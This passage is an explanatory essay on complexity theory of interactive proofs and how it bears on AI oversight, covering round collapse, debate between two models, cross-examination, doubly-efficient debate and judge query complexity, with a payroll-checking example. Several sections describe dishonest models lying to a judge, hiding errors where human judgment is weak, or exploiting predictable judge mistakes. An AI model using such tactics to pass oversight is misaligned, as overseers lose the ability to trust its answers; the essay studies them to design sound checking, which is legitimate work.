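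The protocol also demands more of the prover than the engineer's question seems to require. She wants to know whether any record satisfies the formula, but the prover has to count the records that do. Lund and colleagues asked whether unsatisfiable formulas have an interactive proof in which the prover only has to answer questions about whether formulas can be satisfied. The lecture notes *IP, PH, and PSPACE* still list how powerful such a prover must be as an open problem.

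The formula is another obstacle. Translating a 40,000-line program into logic usually requires extra variables for the intermediate values. There could be millions of these variables, and the protocol would take a round for each. The engineer's own judgment also has no formula, so she cannot evaluate it at *x*₁ = 17.

### Are many rounds necessary?

When Babai introduced Arthur–Merlin protocols, he conjectured that even a polynomial number of rounds could be reduced to one. Given Shamir's theorem, this would mean a single random question and answer could settle every problem in PSPACE. Hardly anyone expects this, but ruling it out would also separate P from PSPACE, which nobody has yet been able to do.

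The evidence is therefore conditional. The main result comes from *Does co-NP have short interactive proofs?* (Boppana, Håstad and Zachos, 1987), which proves that one-round proofs for coNP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. If such proofs existed, a prover could show that a given circuit has a smaller equivalent by sending the smaller circuit and then using one round to prove the coNP claim that the two agree on every input. This takes three messages, which the collapse theorem reduces to two. Every claim of the form "there is a *y* such that for all *z* ..." would fall into AM in the same way. AM lies inside the class of claims of the form "for all *y* there is a *z* such that ...", so the order of "there is" and "for all" would no longer matter and the hierarchy would stop growing at its second level.

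The gain from a few rounds may be even smaller than this theorem implies. Goldreich and colleagues note that AM equals NP under plausible assumptions about circuits. If those assumptions hold, questioning one model for a fixed number of rounds would let the engineer settle no more kinds of claim than reading a single written proof would.

Selman and Sengupta considered whether a slowly growing number of rounds could be enough, specifically a *polylogarithmic* number, which is a fixed power of log *n*. Collapsing that many rounds into one gives a question longer than polynomial but much shorter than exponential. Enough repetition makes the error so small that one well-chosen question works for every input of a given length. Anyone could then publish that question once, and each proof would become a written document again. From this they derived a collapse of the *exponential hierarchy*, the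 counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy for exponentially long computations.

This evidence is somewhat weaker, because a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy would cause the exponential one to collapse too, while nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Selman and Sengupta's method also covers slightly larger numbers of rounds, with a weaker conclusion still:

| If every coNP problem had a proof with this many rounds | Known consequence |
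|---|---|
| A constant number | The polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level |
| (log *n*)^*k* for a fixed *k* | The exponential hierarchy collapses to its third level |
| (log *n*)^(log log *n*) | The double exponential hierarchy collapses |
| *n*^ε for a fixed ε below 1, such as √*n* | Selman and Sengupta left this open |
| About *n*/log *n* | None: sum-check achieves this |

The rows describe growth as *n* increases without limit, so they can be misleading for ordinary values of *n*. When *n* is about a million, (log *n*)^(log log *n*) is around 420,000, while *n*/log *n* is about 52,000.

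A result by Goldreich and colleagues bears on the open row, but it needs a stronger assumption. Suppose √*n* rounds were enough to count the satisfying assignments of a formula with *n* variables. Collapsing them would give a one-round proof whose length grows roughly as 2^(√*n* log *n*), far below 2^*n*. If counting has no one-round proofs of such subexponential length, then √*n* rounds cannot be enough. Under that assumption, Goldreich and colleagues combine sum-check with the speedup theorem in this way to show that, for any reasonable number of messages *m*(*n*), some problem has a proof with *m*(*n*) messages but none whose number of messages grows more slowly, so no general method can do better than divide the number of messages by a constant.

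Oracle results support the same conclusion. In *On the Power of Interaction*, Aiello, Goldwasser and Håstad built a game in which Arthur and Merlin take turns sending strings of *n* bits, with Arthur's chosen at random. Merlin wins if the complete transcript is on a list that the oracle holds. However fast the number of messages grows with *n*, there is a list for which no protocol with a more slowly growing number can determine whether Merlin is likely to win. They also showed that, relative to an oracle, removing rounds unavoidably requires longer messages. Even for a reduction from one constant number of rounds to another, no fixed polynomial bound on Arthur's messages and running time is always enough. So any method for replacing the engineer's follow-ups with a list of questions of much the same length would have to exploit the structure of the problem.

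An oracle can only show that certain proof methods will fail, though, and oracles have already misled people in this field. Aiello and colleagues cited Fortnow and Sipser's oracle as an indication that coNP might not have interactive proofs even with polynomially many rounds. The sum-check protocol later gave coNP such proofs, using a method that does not relativize. Another such method could still reduce the number of rounds.

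For claims like the engineer's, that no record gets the wrong pay, there is a wide gap between the known protocols, which take about *n*/log *n* rounds, and the collapse results, which rule out only round counts that grow more slowly than every fixed power of *n*. Whether √*n* rounds with one prover could be enough for coNP remains open, unless one assumes that coNP has no one-round proofs of subexponential length.

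## How does the count change when two models argue before a judge?

In the protocols so far, a verifier questions one model. In *AI safety via debate*, a second model takes over the questioning. The two models, Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

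Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation and Alice answers Alaska. The judge can't tell from her answer whether a better place exists, but Bob can name one if it does. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one, so two messages are enough however many destinations there are. The debate gets longer when the judge needs help with the ranking. For example, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

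To prove theorems about debate, the paper gives both debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an efficient algorithm that never makes mistakes. This judge uses no randomness and asks no questions. With only one prover, such a verifier would gain nothing from a long conversation. In a debate, the judge doesn't need randomness because Bob wants to expose Alice and will choose the reply that damages her case most.

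### One message for each "there is" or "for all"

The payroll engineer's company has 200 employees. Alice claims that the company can get through a flu outbreak next month. More exactly, there is a roster such that, whichever 20 employees fall ill, some reshuffle of the others still covers every shift. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all", the claim is

∃ roster ∀ sick list ∃ reshuffle: every shift has a healthy worker.

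The debate takes three messages:

1. Alice presents a roster.
2. Bob names 20 employees who fall ill.
3. Alice presents a reshuffle.

The judge then checks a single reshuffled roster, although there are about 1.6 × 10^27 possible sick lists. If the claim is true, Alice has a roster that can be reshuffled to handle any sick list, so she wins whatever Bob does. If it is false, every roster has at least one sick list that no reshuffle can repair, and Bob wins by naming it.

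The same method works for any claim of this form. Alice makes the choice at each "there is" and Bob makes it at each "for all", so each additional quantifier adds one message. If Alice goes first, debates with *k* messages settle exactly the claims with *k* alternating quantifiers that start with "there is", which form level *k* of the polynomial hierarchy. Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, credit Stockmeyer with describing the hierarchy through games of this kind. They also prove that the correspondence holds when the judge may toss a few coins and reads only a few bits.

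Debates with polynomially many messages can decide every problem in PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, attributes this result to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, whose 1981 paper predates interactive proofs.

| Messages | What a debate can settle | What one prover facing random questions can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second level of the hierarchy | AM |
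| 3 | Third level | AM |
| Any fixed number *k* of at least 2 | Level *k* | AM |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |

A two-message debate in which Bob speaks first can do everything that one prover can do in any fixed number of rounds, because AM is contained in the class of claims of the form "for all *y* there is a *z*".

*AI safety via debate* calls each message a round, while a round in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) contains one message from each debater.

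### Why polynomially many messages reach PSPACE

Debates cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can search all possible debates one branch at a time, as it did for conversations with one prover. A counting example helps show why debates can reach PSPACE. The formula *x*₁ AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃) has three satisfying assignments. Suppose Alice claims it has four.

Alice has to divide her total between the assignments where *x*₁ is false and those where it is true. The correct numbers are 0 and 3, but hers must add up to 4, so at least one of them is wrong. If she answers 1 and 3, Bob points to the 1. She divides it according to *x*₂, and Bob again points to a wrong number. After one more division, she is claiming that one particular assignment satisfies the formula when it doesn't, and she loses when the judge tries it.

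The debate takes six messages for three variables and 600 for 300 variables, almost the same as the 599 in sum-check. But if Bob plays well, a false count is always rejected, while sum-check has a tiny chance of accepting one. The judge also evaluates the formula only on ordinary true-or-false values, never at a point like *x*₁ = 17. A person could therefore replace the formula, as long as she could reliably answer yes or no on a single case.

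A similar game covers the rest of PSPACE. Lecture slides from the University of Washington present it as an argument over whether there is a path from *s* to *t*. One player says there is and names a point in the middle. The other picks the half he doubts, and they repeat this until the path is a single step.

A computer with a small memory can run for 2^300 steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is short. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes" and gives the snapshot from halfway through. If she is lying, in at least one half of the run the computer wouldn't get from the first snapshot to the last, and Bob picks that half. They then repeat the exchange on the half he picked. After 300 exchanges, or 600 messages, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

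Bob must pick the right half every time. If Alice confines her lie to one half at each stage and Bob chooses at random, he will follow it to the end only once in 2^300 attempts. According to Feigenbaum, random opponents are as good as strategic ones when the number of messages is polynomial, but this requires a different protocol, such as sum-check, in which a false claim leads to another false claim for almost any question the verifier might ask.

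### Why the messages don't collapse

With one prover, the verifier could save messages by asking questions before the prover committed. If Bob did this in the flu debate, he would name his 20 sick employees before seeing a roster, and Alice could leave those 20 off it.

A bad roster may fail on only one of the 1.6 × 10^27 lists, and Bob can find that list because he sees the roster first. If he had to choose before seeing it, naming many lists at once might not be enough, because different bad rosters may fail on different lists. If Alice's opening message has 100 bits, Bob might need a separate reply for each of the 2^100 openings. The engineer in the earlier example needed only 120 questions because each random question exposed a false opening at least half the time. The definition of a debate doesn't guarantee that random replies will expose false openings that often.

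This shows only that one way of shortening debates fails. Nobody knows another. If, for some fixed *k* of at least 1, every debate with *k* + 1 messages could shrink to *k*, whoever speaks first, then every debate with *k* + 2 messages could too. After Alice's opening, the remaining *k* + 1 messages form a debate that Bob starts, which shrinks to *k*. The full debate then has *k* + 1 messages, so it shrinks to *k* as well. Longer debates of any fixed length would shrink in the same way, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to level *k*.

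*On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (2008) calls it "a reasonable complexity-theoretic assumption" that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. If P equaled NP, the hierarchy would collapse, and the judge could settle every debate of fixed length without hearing either side.

So each added message probably lets debates settle new kinds of claims, while a few extra rounds with one prover do not. But not every question benefits from a longer debate. The vacation question still needs only two messages if the judge can compare any two places.

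### What the provers can overhear

So far, Alice and Bob have both heard the whole conversation. If the engineer instead questions two models separately, so that neither can hear the other's conversation, she can settle much harder problems with very few messages. This section uses two larger classes: *EXP*, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and *NEXP*, those where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

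| Who answers | One question and one answer each | Polynomially many messages |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | AM | PSPACE |
| Two opponents, questioned in private | PSPACE | EXP |
| Two allies, questioned in private | NEXP | NEXP |

Two models that both want the engineer to accept are still useful, because she can compare their answers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that such a pair can settle every problem in NEXP.

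The engineer wants to check a proof far too long to read. If it existed on paper, she could look up entries at random, but a single model could invent entries to suit her questions. So she asks the first model for 100 entries, then picks one of them at random and asks the second model for it. The second model receives only that one question, so its possible answers amount to a fixed document. If any of the first model's 100 answers differs from this document, she notices with probability at least 1/100. If this happens in each of 1,000 repetitions, the pair escapes detection with probability at most about 1 in 23,000.

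The two models may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same model would work, as long as neither sees the other's question. The full protocol of Babai and colleagues needed many messages. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits Feige and Lovász with reducing this to one question and one answer for each prover.

But adding provers helps only if their questions are related. Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, showed that if each prover gets an independent random question, polynomially many provers can settle no more problems than one can. In one of their examples of related questions, the verifier asks the first prover for values that satisfy one clause of a formula, and asks the second for the value of a single variable in that clause. If every assignment violates at least 30% of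 the clauses, the verifier rejects their answers at least 10% of the time.

Independent questions can still shorten the messages. In a protocol by Aaronson and colleagues, two provers show that a formula of size *n* is satisfiable, or nearly so, using messages of about √*n* bits. The judge asks one prover about a list of clauses and the other about a list of variables. The lists are long enough that some variable probably appears in both, so the judge can check whether the provers' answers agree.

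In a *refereed game*, the judge questions two opponents privately. Feigenbaum reports that Feige and Kilian determined the power of these games in 1997. One question and answer for each opponent is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE. An open debate is believed to need a growing number of messages to do the same. With polynomially many messages, refereed games reach EXP. Gutoski described the power of games with any fixed number of turns from three upward as an open question.

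The count also depends on what the competing provers know about each other. Kiwi and colleagues studied a version in which the second prover knows in advance how the first would answer any question. The verifier asks the first prover one of two questions, then shows both to the second prover and asks how the first would answer each. If the second prover misreports the first, the verifier catches the lie at least half the time, because the second prover doesn't know which question the first received. With this arrangement, one private exchange with each prover is enough to decide every problem in NEXP.

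### What the debate proposal says about length

*AI safety via debate* argues that debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. For example, a full case for visiting Alaska would cover beaches, temperatures and passports, but in a debate the opposing model attacks the weakest point and the two models discuss only that. This works only if one exposed flaw is enough to lose, even if the debater made other good points. The paper warns that human judges may find this rule unnatural, since they might still believe a convincing argument after learning that the same debater's other argument was misleading.

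Some questions need a longer debate. Checking the average over a large set of data means repeatedly splitting the set in half. For a million pay slips, that takes 20 splits, or about 40 messages, and the judge has to understand how the models describe each subset. Random processes are even harder. If Alice describes a simulation with chance events, she can choose events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

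The paper also considers a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle any problem in PSPACE, much as an amateur can check that each move in a game of Go is legal and then count the score. With real people, this kind of judging may lead to more errors, according to the paper.

If a debate would take too long, the judge should reward a model for saying so, but only if the model can defend that claim. For example, Alice might claim that nobody can settle a certain game within 100 moves. Alice and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim was false.

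The judge's confidence doesn't reliably show when the debate should stop. After hearing "Bali", the judge may feel certain only because they have forgotten about the passport. The debate should continue until one model no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Researchers can test for this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If the judge's opinion still changes with every new statement at the end, the debate isn't working.

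In the paper's one formal experiment, the judge was a classifier. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns revealing one pixel to the judge, which could not see the rest. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest program won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. When the liar could change its answer, the honest program won 59.7% and 74.4% of the time. Starting from four pixels and no commitment, making the liar commit raised the honest program's win rate by 25.5 percentage points, while adding two pixels raised it by 14.7.

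The paper reports only informal games with human judges. Its theorems assume a judge who never makes mistakes, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Bob may build his case on premises that both models know to be true but the judge rejects. The paper suggests testing whether longer debates help by comparing debates of one, two and three steps on questions where people are prone to bias.

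## How much of a long exchange must the human read?

A longer exchange can leave the human with less to read. Suppose the payroll engineer runs the old and new programs on twenty years of time-clock records, which contain a million entries for 200 employees working 250 days a year. The grand totals differ because the new program gets one entry wrong, and she wants to find it.

She could compare the two programs' results for every entry, or she could split the entries into *b* equal parts and ask for both programs' subtotals for each part. Only one pair of subtotals differs, so she splits that part into *b* again and continues until one entry is left. This takes log_*b*(1,000,000) rounds, rounded up, with *b* comparisons in each. The last column assumes that each round takes a minute to run and each comparison takes her five seconds.

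| Parts per round | Rounds | Comparisons | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 hours 49 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,389 hours |

Splitting into ten parts instead of two removes 14 rounds and adds only 20 comparisons. Splitting into 1,000 removes four more rounds but adds 1,940 comparisons. A few rounds therefore give her most of the benefit, unless a comparison takes her much longer than a round. In that case she should split in two, especially since she then only has to check the first half. If it is wrong, she can skip the second, and if it is right, the second must be wrong.

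The search works because each pair of subtotals shows whether the error is in the part it covers. Even here, several errors could make the search fail. If the new program overpays one entry by $40 and underpays another by $40, a part that contains both will look correct.

Most claims that an overseer wants to check have no subtotals. Suppose the model instead gives a million-step argument that the new program complies with the employment contract. It can summarize the first half as "the program handles hourly staff correctly", but this summary looks the same whether or not that half contains an error, so the engineer would have to check the half itself. More rounds help her only if a summary exposes the error, or if someone who has already found it tells her where to look.

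### A verifier who cannot read the whole input

The collapse theorem for a fixed number of rounds does not reflect savings like those in the table, because its verifier has time to read all million entries. The engineer is more like a verifier who can look up only a small part of the input. Theorists call a protocol for such a verifier an *interactive proof of proximity*. The prover sees the whole input, and the verifier chooses which bits to look up.

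This verifier cannot catch every false claim. If one bit in a million is wrong and she reads only 1,000 of the bits, she will probably miss it. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, gives the usual definition, which requires her to reject only inputs that are *far* from correct. An input is far from correct if more than some chosen share of its bits, such as 1%, would have to change to make the claim true.

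Even a short hint from the prover can save the verifier a lot of reading. *On Locally Verifiable Proofs of Proximity* (Gur, 2017) gives the example of a string made of two palindromes in a row, such as "noondeed". Without help, the verifier must read at least about √*n* letters of a string of length *n*, or roughly 1,000 in a million. If the prover tells her where the first palindrome ends, which takes about 20 bits, she can pick a few random letters and compare each with its mirror image. The number of letters she must read then no longer depends on the length of the string.

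Gur and Rothblum (2017), in *A Hierarchy Theorem for Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, proved that adding rounds can reduce the verifier's work further. They found a single problem where, for every constant *r*, the verifier can finish in some time *t* = *n*^O(1/*r*) with a number of rounds proportional to *r*², but needs at least *t*^100 with *r* rounds. Any other constant could replace the 100. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of log *n*, the verifier's time also falls to a fixed power of log *n*.

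The problem is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by three. The verifier can only look up values in an encoded version of the string, which extends it to a polynomial much as sum-check extends a formula. Strings that differ in even one bit have encodings that differ almost everywhere, so the encoding of a string that does not have this property is far from the encoding of every string that does.

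The protocol resembles the search for the wrong entry. For a million bits and two layers, the prover splits the bits into groups of a thousand, finds each group's remainder after division by three, and then combines the thousand remainders. With six layers, each group has ten members, which shortens the messages and reduces the verifier's work. In each layer, a sum-check exchange reduces a claim about one value to a claim about one value in the layer below. At the end, the verifier looks up a value in the encoded input. Each of the *r* layers takes about *r* rounds, so the total number of rounds grows as *r*².

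The lower bound depends on no unproven assumption, unlike the evidence that polynomially many rounds with one prover are more powerful than one round. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson had earlier shown how to turn a fast protocol with few rounds into a small circuit with few layers. Razborov and Smolensky had already proved that small circuits of this kind cannot count modulo three, even approximately.

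This doesn't contradict the collapse theorem, which allows the verifier's work to rise from *t* to some power of *t*. But if the engineer spends 30 seconds on each lookup, she finishes a longer protocol with 100 lookups in 50 minutes, while a shorter one with 100², or 10,000, lookups takes her 83 hours. Gur and Rothblum also used their theorem to show that Babai and Moran's way of removing rounds is close to the best possible among methods that use the original prover and verifier only as black boxes.

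The match with human oversight is still imperfect. If the new program underpaid one of the 200 employees for all twenty years, only 0.5% of the entries would be wrong, and a verifier with a 1% tolerance could accept them. Encoding the records would solve this problem, but a computer the engineer trusts would first have to read them all.

She also has to read what the prover sends. For problems that shallow circuits can solve, Goldreich describes a trade-off in which the number of input bits the verifier looks up times the number of bits the prover sends is roughly *n*, the length of the input, ignoring smaller factors. For an input of a million bits, she could look up 1,000 and receive about 1,000, or look up 100 and receive about 10,000. Under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, for some of these problems no protocol can do much better.

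The extra rounds could be unnecessary because an AI model has limited computing power. According to Gur, one or two rounds are enough if the verifier only has to guard against provers with limited computing power, under reasonable cryptographic assumptions. But these methods need a claim with a precise mathematical definition, so they would not help the engineer check whether the program does what the contract intends.

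The verifier can also avoid reading most of the prover's messages. Arnon, Chiesa and Yogev showed that any interactive proof can be converted into one that has the same number of rounds but requires the verifier to read only a constant number of bits from each message. Their result generalizes the *PCP theorem*, which says that a prover can write a proof of any NP claim so that the verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen bits. However, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that may consult a black box, such as a person's judgment.

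### Pointing to a single error

Two opposing models can save the judge most of the reading even when the argument depends on human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* credits Barnes and Christiano (2020) with a method called *cross-examination*. Suppose Alice claims that a computation with a million steps ends in "yes":

1. Alice writes out every step and its result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it uses.
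3. The judge reads that step and those earlier results. If the step does not follow from them, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob loses.

If Alice's claim is true and she writes the steps correctly, Bob has no wrong step to name. If it is false, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the true answer. Bob runs the computation himself and names the first step where his result differs from hers. He names the first because a later step may follow correctly from an earlier mistake, and he would lose if he named that one.

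Alice and Bob could instead use the halving game described earlier, which takes 40 messages for a million steps. The judge must check that each of the 20 memory snapshots is well formed, so if the program uses a megabyte of memory, the judge has about 20 megabytes to read. Cross-examination takes two messages, and the judge reads one step and the results it depends on. The shorter exchange also requires less reading here, because Alice's single message contains everything Bob needs to find the error.

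But Alice has to be able to write that message. An AI model can write out a million steps, while a run of 2^300 steps would never fit into a message. The halving game can still handle such a run if the debaters have enough computing power to know the snapshots.

Barnes and Christiano's idea also covers computations that are too long to write out. The judge and the debaters may question separate copies of either model that have not seen the rest of the conversation. For a language model, this only requires removing the earlier messages from its input. Like the two separately questioned allies, the copies cannot adjust their answers to fit one another. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, questioning copies in this way extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

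### When the steps need human judgment

The earlier theorems about debate assumed that both models had unlimited computing power, so an honest model might need far more time to defend the truth than anyone could give it. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest model must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge must also do much less work than the debaters.

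*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that cross-examination meets these conditions. For a computation with *T* steps, the honest model's work grows as *T* log *T*. Any step may need human judgment, but the judge consults a person at most once, and only if the disputed step needs it.

Suppose that checking the payroll program against the employment contract raises 10,000 questions of interpretation. Alice predicts how a person would answer each of them and builds her argument on those predictions. Bob makes his own predictions and objects to one of hers. The engineer answers only that question, and her answer decides the debate.

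This saving depends on how well the models predict people. Both are assumed to have learned how a person would answer every question, either from their original training or from earlier debates. A person must also be able, at least in principle, to check the complete argument step by step, so the theorem does not cover a correct answer that a model reached by a method it cannot explain in such steps.

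In the paper, these human answers are meant for training. Once the models are in use, no person judges the debate, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The number of calls to human judgment is therefore a measure of the human work needed for each training debate.

People often disagree, so the paper also includes a version in which the answer to each question is random. In one example, a researcher asks a model to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

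When the argument needs an actual answer to continue, the models draw one at random according to Alice's estimate. To do this, Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. The result is random if either side is honest. This prevents Alice from picking convenient chance events, which was a problem in the original debate proposal.

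Small errors in the estimates can still add up, so the theorem limits how sensitive the conclusion may be to individual judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K* points. If a plan is acceptable only when 100 separate judgments are all favorable, *K* can be as high as about 100.

The number of human answers then grows as *K*² but does not depend on the length of the computation. The paper calls this number constant when *K* is constant, but the protocol as written requires 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 answers to the disputed question. Even for *K* = 1, this is about 20 million answers, which would take one person more than 160 working years at a minute each.

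The number is so high because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's estimate, or less than 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary poll would need about 90,000 answers just to bring its standard error down to that size. A tighter analysis could probably reduce the 20 million considerably, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But the theorem shows only that a longer argument will not require more human answers, not that a person could give them in a reasonable time.

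### Counting the bits that the judge reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's reading more precisely. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide every debate about it correctly. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The count includes bits of the input and the transcript.

Their basic bound comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of simple gates, each with two inputs, solves the problem. Alice argues that its output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1:

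1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own value for the output gate is 1, he can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.

The judge knows the layout of the circuit and can check whether the three values fit. Reading the number takes log₂(size) bits, and the values take three more, so the total is

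log₂(size) + 3.

The judge reads 23 bits for a circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million. It reads one more bit each time the number of gates doubles, so it reads 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates.

The judge can also follow the circuit from its output back to its input. If Alice says that an AND gate gives 0, she points to one of its inputs that is 0. If she says that an OR gate gives 0, Bob objects by pointing to an input that is 1. After one choice per layer, they reach a bit of the input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads the whole debate, which has only one bit per layer. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, she reads 1,001 bits, including the input bit. With cross-examination, she reads only 23 bits, although the transcript is much longer.

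If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read more than log₂ *n* bits. She has one place to look first, two possible second places depending on the bit she saw, four possible third places, and so on. If she reads ℓ bits, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places where she could ever look. These must include all *n* input bits, so 2^ℓ must be greater than *n*. For 2^20 input bits, she must read at least 21 bits. If a circuit with 2^20 gates solves the problem, 23 are enough for cross-examination, so it is almost optimal.

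It would be hard to prove that any natural problem needs much more than log₂ *n* bits. The cross-examination bound implies that a problem requiring log₂ *n* + 6 bits also requires a circuit with at least 8*n* gates, but the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem in NP is about 5*n*.

The same trick works for every problem that debate can settle, including those in PSPACE that have no known small circuit. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate with polynomially many messages. Alice then writes out the polynomial-size computation that the judge would normally do to decide who won, and Bob points to a gate in it. The judge checks only this gate and need not read the rest of the argument.

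The judge's original computation has polynomial size, so the logarithm of that size grows only in proportion to log *n*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems for which O(log *n*) bits are enough are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. This class is PSPACE with an extra set of instructions of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length.

They conclude that inputs of a million bits need only around 20 queries, however hard the problem. This leaves out a constant factor that depends on the problem. If the judge's original computation takes *n*³ gates, the bound is about 63 bits, which is still very little.

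The proof also limits how long a useful debate can be. If the judge reads at most ℓ bits, the debaters never need to write more than 2^ℓ bits each. For a judge who reads at most ten bits, letting each side write more than 1,024 bits adds no power.

The debaters shorten a debate by leaving out the exchanges that the judge would never read. Suppose the judge never reads the seventh bit from either side. Alice's eighth bit may still depend on Bob's seventh, so an honest Alice makes up a seventh bit for him and continues as though he had sent it. Her winning strategy works against any bit Bob could have sent, including the one she made up.

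Letting the judge toss coins barely changes these results. For a problem that depends on every input bit, a judge who may err a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. In their 1995 work on *probabilistically checkable debates*, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that a judge with a few random coins can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits from the debate. Their number is constant because it excludes the bits the judge reads from the input.

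### What a bit costs a person

Twenty of the 23 bits in the example only show the judge where to look, and a computer could read them for her. The other three are trivial to check, since anyone can see that 1 AND 0 gives 0. If human oversight required only this, the engineer could check a million-step argument in seconds.

A step in a real argument can take much longer to judge. Suppose Bob disputes the statement "A shift that starts at 11 p.m. on Saturday counts as Sunday work under clause 14." The engineer may have to read the whole contract and find out how the company has handled such shifts before. This is one call to human judgment, but it could take her a day. Alice could break the step into smaller ones, but only if the meaning of the clause divides into parts that make sense separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when the debate includes questions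 about human values.

Their theorems also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate removes this assumption for arguments that the honest model can write out and check in polynomial time. For other arguments, a dishonest model may be able to hide an error that an honest one cannot find, so Bob has no step to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between actual language models come close to the theoretical numbers.

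Reading so little also makes each judgment matter more. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects one correct step in 10,000, and always the same ones. If she checked a random step of a correct million-step argument, she would make a mistake only 0.01% of the time. But in cross-examination Bob chooses the step. She would reject about 100 of the argument's steps, and if he can predict which ones, he wins every time.

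Alice can use the engineer's weaknesses too. If the engineer accepts a certain kind of false step, Alice can put her error in a step of that kind, and Bob gains nothing by pointing to it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can still work when human judgment is wrong on some questions, even if those questions are few or randomly chosen.

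## How many rounds does it take to check one model when the answer rests on human judgment?

Cross-examination needs at most one human judgment, but it also needs a second model that can find the first model's errors and has a reason to report them. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi argue that relying on such a model may be unrealistic, and look for ways to check a single model instead.

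Polynomially many rounds of questioning are enough to check one model's answer to any problem in PSPACE, but only when the computation is precisely defined. For some claims that depend on human judgment, no number of rounds saves the human much work.

### Why more rounds can't replace the human's answers

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a formula at a random point such as (17, 60, 5). Suppose the payroll engineer's judgment replaces the formula. She decides whether a shift deserves double pay from three yes-or-no facts: whether it ran overnight, whether it fell on a holiday and whether the employee was on call. She can judge any of the eight combinations, but she can't judge a shift where "overnight" equals 17.

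A computer can take a polynomial that matches her eight verdicts and calculate its value at (17, 60, 5) as a weighted sum of the verdicts. None of the eight weights is zero, so the computer needs every verdict. With 20 facts instead of three, she would have to give more than a million verdicts to finish the protocol, and with those verdicts she could do the count without the model.

A different protocol wouldn't help. Suppose the honest model truthfully claims that the human judge would approve all 10,000 decisions the new program made, and convinces her through a protocol in which she judges 1,000 of them herself. However many rounds the protocol has, at least one decision has at most a 10% chance of being judged by her.

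Now suppose she would reject that decision. A dishonest model can send the same messages an honest one would have sent if she approved of everything. The conversation goes as before unless she judges that decision, so the false claim passes at least 90% of the time.

If a protocol always accepts true claims and its human verifier judges *q* of the *N* decisions, some false claim passes with probability at least 1 − *q*/*N*. To bring this down to 1/3, she must judge at least 6,667 of 10,000 decisions. If she has a formula for the verdicts, sum-check avoids this problem because she can evaluate the corresponding polynomial outside the ordinary cases, where changing one verdict changes almost every value.

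Fortnow and Sipser's oracle for coNP relies on the same weakness. It can be asked exponentially many different questions, so a verifier who can ask only polynomially many will almost certainly miss the one that matters. Chang and colleagues later proved that IP and PSPACE differ under almost every oracle, so the failure isn't limited to one artificial example.

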